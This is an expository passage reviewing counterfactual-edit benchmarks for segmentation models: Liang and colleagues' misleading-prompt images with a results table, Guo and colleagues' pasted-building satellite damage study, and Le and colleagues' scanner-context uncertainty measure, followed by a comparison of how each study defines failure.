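Replacing a bus with a taxi changes the object itself. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, kept the object's outline and changed one of its properties or its surroundings. Their benchmark, which appeared in May 2026, has 2,146 edited images of three kinds:

- **Surface pattern:** a suitcase gets the markings of a giraffe. It is still a "suitcase", and "giraffe" is the misleading prompt.
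- **Surroundings:** a teddy bear sits in a snowy landscape. It is still a "teddy bear", and "polar bear" is the misleading prompt.
- **Material:** an aeroplane becomes a cloud of the same shape. The right prompt is now "cloud", and "real airplane" is the misleading one.

One AI model wrote the editing instructions and another carried them out, producing 48,423 images. People discarded images with badly aligned masks or implausible edits and kept an image only if at least two of three reviewers approved it, which left 4.4% of them. The reviewers judged the quality of the edits, not whether they caused a model to fail, so this selection gives less reason to expect inflated failure rates than CounterAnimal's, which kept animals that were difficult for a CLIP model.

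A model fails if it accepts the misleading prompt, meaning it returns a mask with confidence above a set threshold. The table gives the percentage of misleading prompts that each system accepted. The last column gives an F1 score, from 0 to 100, for how well each system segmented the object when the prompt was correct.

| System | Surface | Surroundings | Material | All | Right prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
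| SAM 3 | 10.3 | 7.9 | 66.3 | 21.2 | 65.4 |
| OpenSeeD | 1.1 | 4.7 | 63.3 | 14.9 | 41.3 |
| OWLv2 with SAM | 7.0 | 25.5 | 62.7 | 23.6 | 49.5 |
| YOLO-World | 18.7 | 70.5 | 89.6 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 94.5 | 60.3 |
| SAM 3 with GPT-5.5 | 8.1 | 12.0 | 29.2 | 13.5 | 75.1 |

Grounded SAM 2 segments objects nearly as well as SAM 3 when the prompt is correct, but it accepts almost any misleading prompt. OpenSeeD accepts fewer misleading prompts than SAM 3, but it also does much worse with correct ones, so it may simply reject more prompts overall.

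In the last row, GPT-5.5 uses SAM 3 as a tool and checks its masks. This more than halved the failures on changed materials. But it didn't help with changed surroundings, such as the teddy bear in the snow, which are the closest of the three cases to a duck in a forest. Failures there rose from 7.9% to 12.0%, slightly more than chance would usually produce with 593 images.

These rates don't isolate the effect of the snow, because SAM 3 might sometimes segment a teddy bear on a sofa too when prompted with "polar bear". Running the misleading prompt on the unedited photograph as well would show how many of the failures the new surroundings caused.

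In the material edits, shape is the misleading cue, whereas in the bird experiments it is the core feature. A model that relies on shape would not be misled by the giraffe pattern but would still accept the cloud as an aeroplane. The result also depends heavily on the word "real", because people call a crystal statue of a dove a dove. Some of the 66.3% may therefore come from models ignoring that word.

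Liang and colleagues also count *concept swaps*, in which a model fails to segment the object when given the right prompt but segments it when given the misleading one. SAM 3 did this for 37.8% of the material edits. Grounded SAM 2 did it for only 2.5%, but that is because it accepted nearly every prompt, right or misleading.

### Moving buildings and changing scanners

Guo and colleagues kept labels valid in a different way in their satellite study. They pasted each building, with a narrow rim of its surroundings, onto open ground at least two pixels from any other building. The edit covered no labelled building, so every neighbour kept its label.

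When they moved intact buildings in among damaged ones, the models often labelled the moved buildings as damaged. When they moved damaged buildings to intact neighbourhoods, the seven models they examined still labelled those buildings as damaged in only 11–23% of cases. A simple effect of the pasting is therefore unlikely, because a visible seam that made buildings look damaged could explain the first result but not the second.

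In a third version, the researchers removed the building by inpainting and left its damaged surroundings. The correct output was again "nothing there", but the models assigned a damage level to 56–89% of the empty sites. The models locate buildings themselves, and the researchers used the building's outline only to score the site.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model on only the building and a four-pixel rim. It classified 90–91% of the damaged buildings as damaged after the move and only 4–5% of the intact ones, so the pixels of the building were usually enough. But it missed 38–46% of real destroyed buildings in mostly intact surroundings, six to seven times its miss rate for destroyed buildings among similar neighbours. Since its input excluded the neighbourhood, those misses must have another cause, such as the rarity of isolated damage.

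Results on edited images were a poor guide to how well a remedy works on real ones. A model retrained on pasted buildings found 88% of similar pasted buildings in a test, but its balanced accuracy on real buildings that differed from their neighbours was 66.6%, down from 66.9% before retraining. Guo and colleagues' own remedy combines an existing model with two others, the model that sees only the building and one trained with swapped surroundings. With this remedy, 40–69% fewer intact buildings were misclassified as damaged because of a damaged neighbourhood, but errors on real buildings that differed from their neighbours fell by only 8–18%.

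Some cues affect the whole image, so they can't be removed or pasted in. In *TRACE-Seg3D*, Le, Le and Tran (2026) study scanners and scanning protocols that change how a brain scan looks without changing the tumour. Their network condenses each scan into two lists of numbers, one meant to describe the disease and the other the imaging context. To test a prediction, they keep the first list, replace the second with lists from other patients' scans, and have the network segment the tumour again.

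For each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, they compute how much the predicted probability of tumour varies:

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - \bar p)^2},$$

where p_k is the probability with the k-th replacement and p̄ is the average. They use two replacements. If these give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and u is 0.3, which would warn a doctor that the outline depends on the imaging context at that point.

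The method needs no correct mask, so it can run on new patients. But a low u is weak evidence that the network's output doesn't depend on the scanner. Only the short list changes, and the rest of the network still receives features from the original scan, which may contain traces of the scanner. Training also penalises the network when its output changes with the list, so the network could learn not to use the list and still respond to the scanner. Le and colleagues don't assume that the two lists separate disease from context perfectly. Scanning the same patient on two machines would be a more direct test.

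### What each test counts as a failure

| Study | What changes | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Shetty and colleagues | One object disappears | Another class's IoU moves by at least a threshold, up or down |
| Li, Juvekar and colleagues | One object replaces another | The model marks pixels for the absent object; more pixels count as worse |
| Liang and colleagues | Surface, surroundings or material | The model accepts a misleading prompt with enough confidence |
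| Guo and colleagues | The neighbourhood of a building | The damage decision is wrong after the move |
| Le and colleagues | The network's summary of the imaging context | No fixed rule; a higher u means a less stable prediction |

The removal test and the scanner test measure change, so a model that is consistently wrong can pass. If it labels a sidewalk "road" both with and without the car, the sidewalk's IoU is the same in both images. Liang et al. and Guo et al. count wrong answers after the edit, which catches this model, but a researcher may then attribute to the edit mistakes the model would have made anyway. Scoring both images against the correct answer avoids both problems if the researcher reports how many answers went from right to wrong and how many were wrong from the start.

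The rules can also give different results for the same mask. If a model is prompted for the bus that is no longer there and marks half of the taxi and nothing else, its CMS is 0.5, half as bad as marking the whole taxi. Liang and colleagues would count this mask as a complete failure if the model's confidence is above the threshold and as no failure if it is below. CMS does not depend on confidence. They also call a false mask "aligned" with the object only if its IoU is at least 0.3. If the model marked just a quarter of the taxi, the IoU would be 0.25, so they would class the mask as unaligned even though every marked pixel lies on the taxi.
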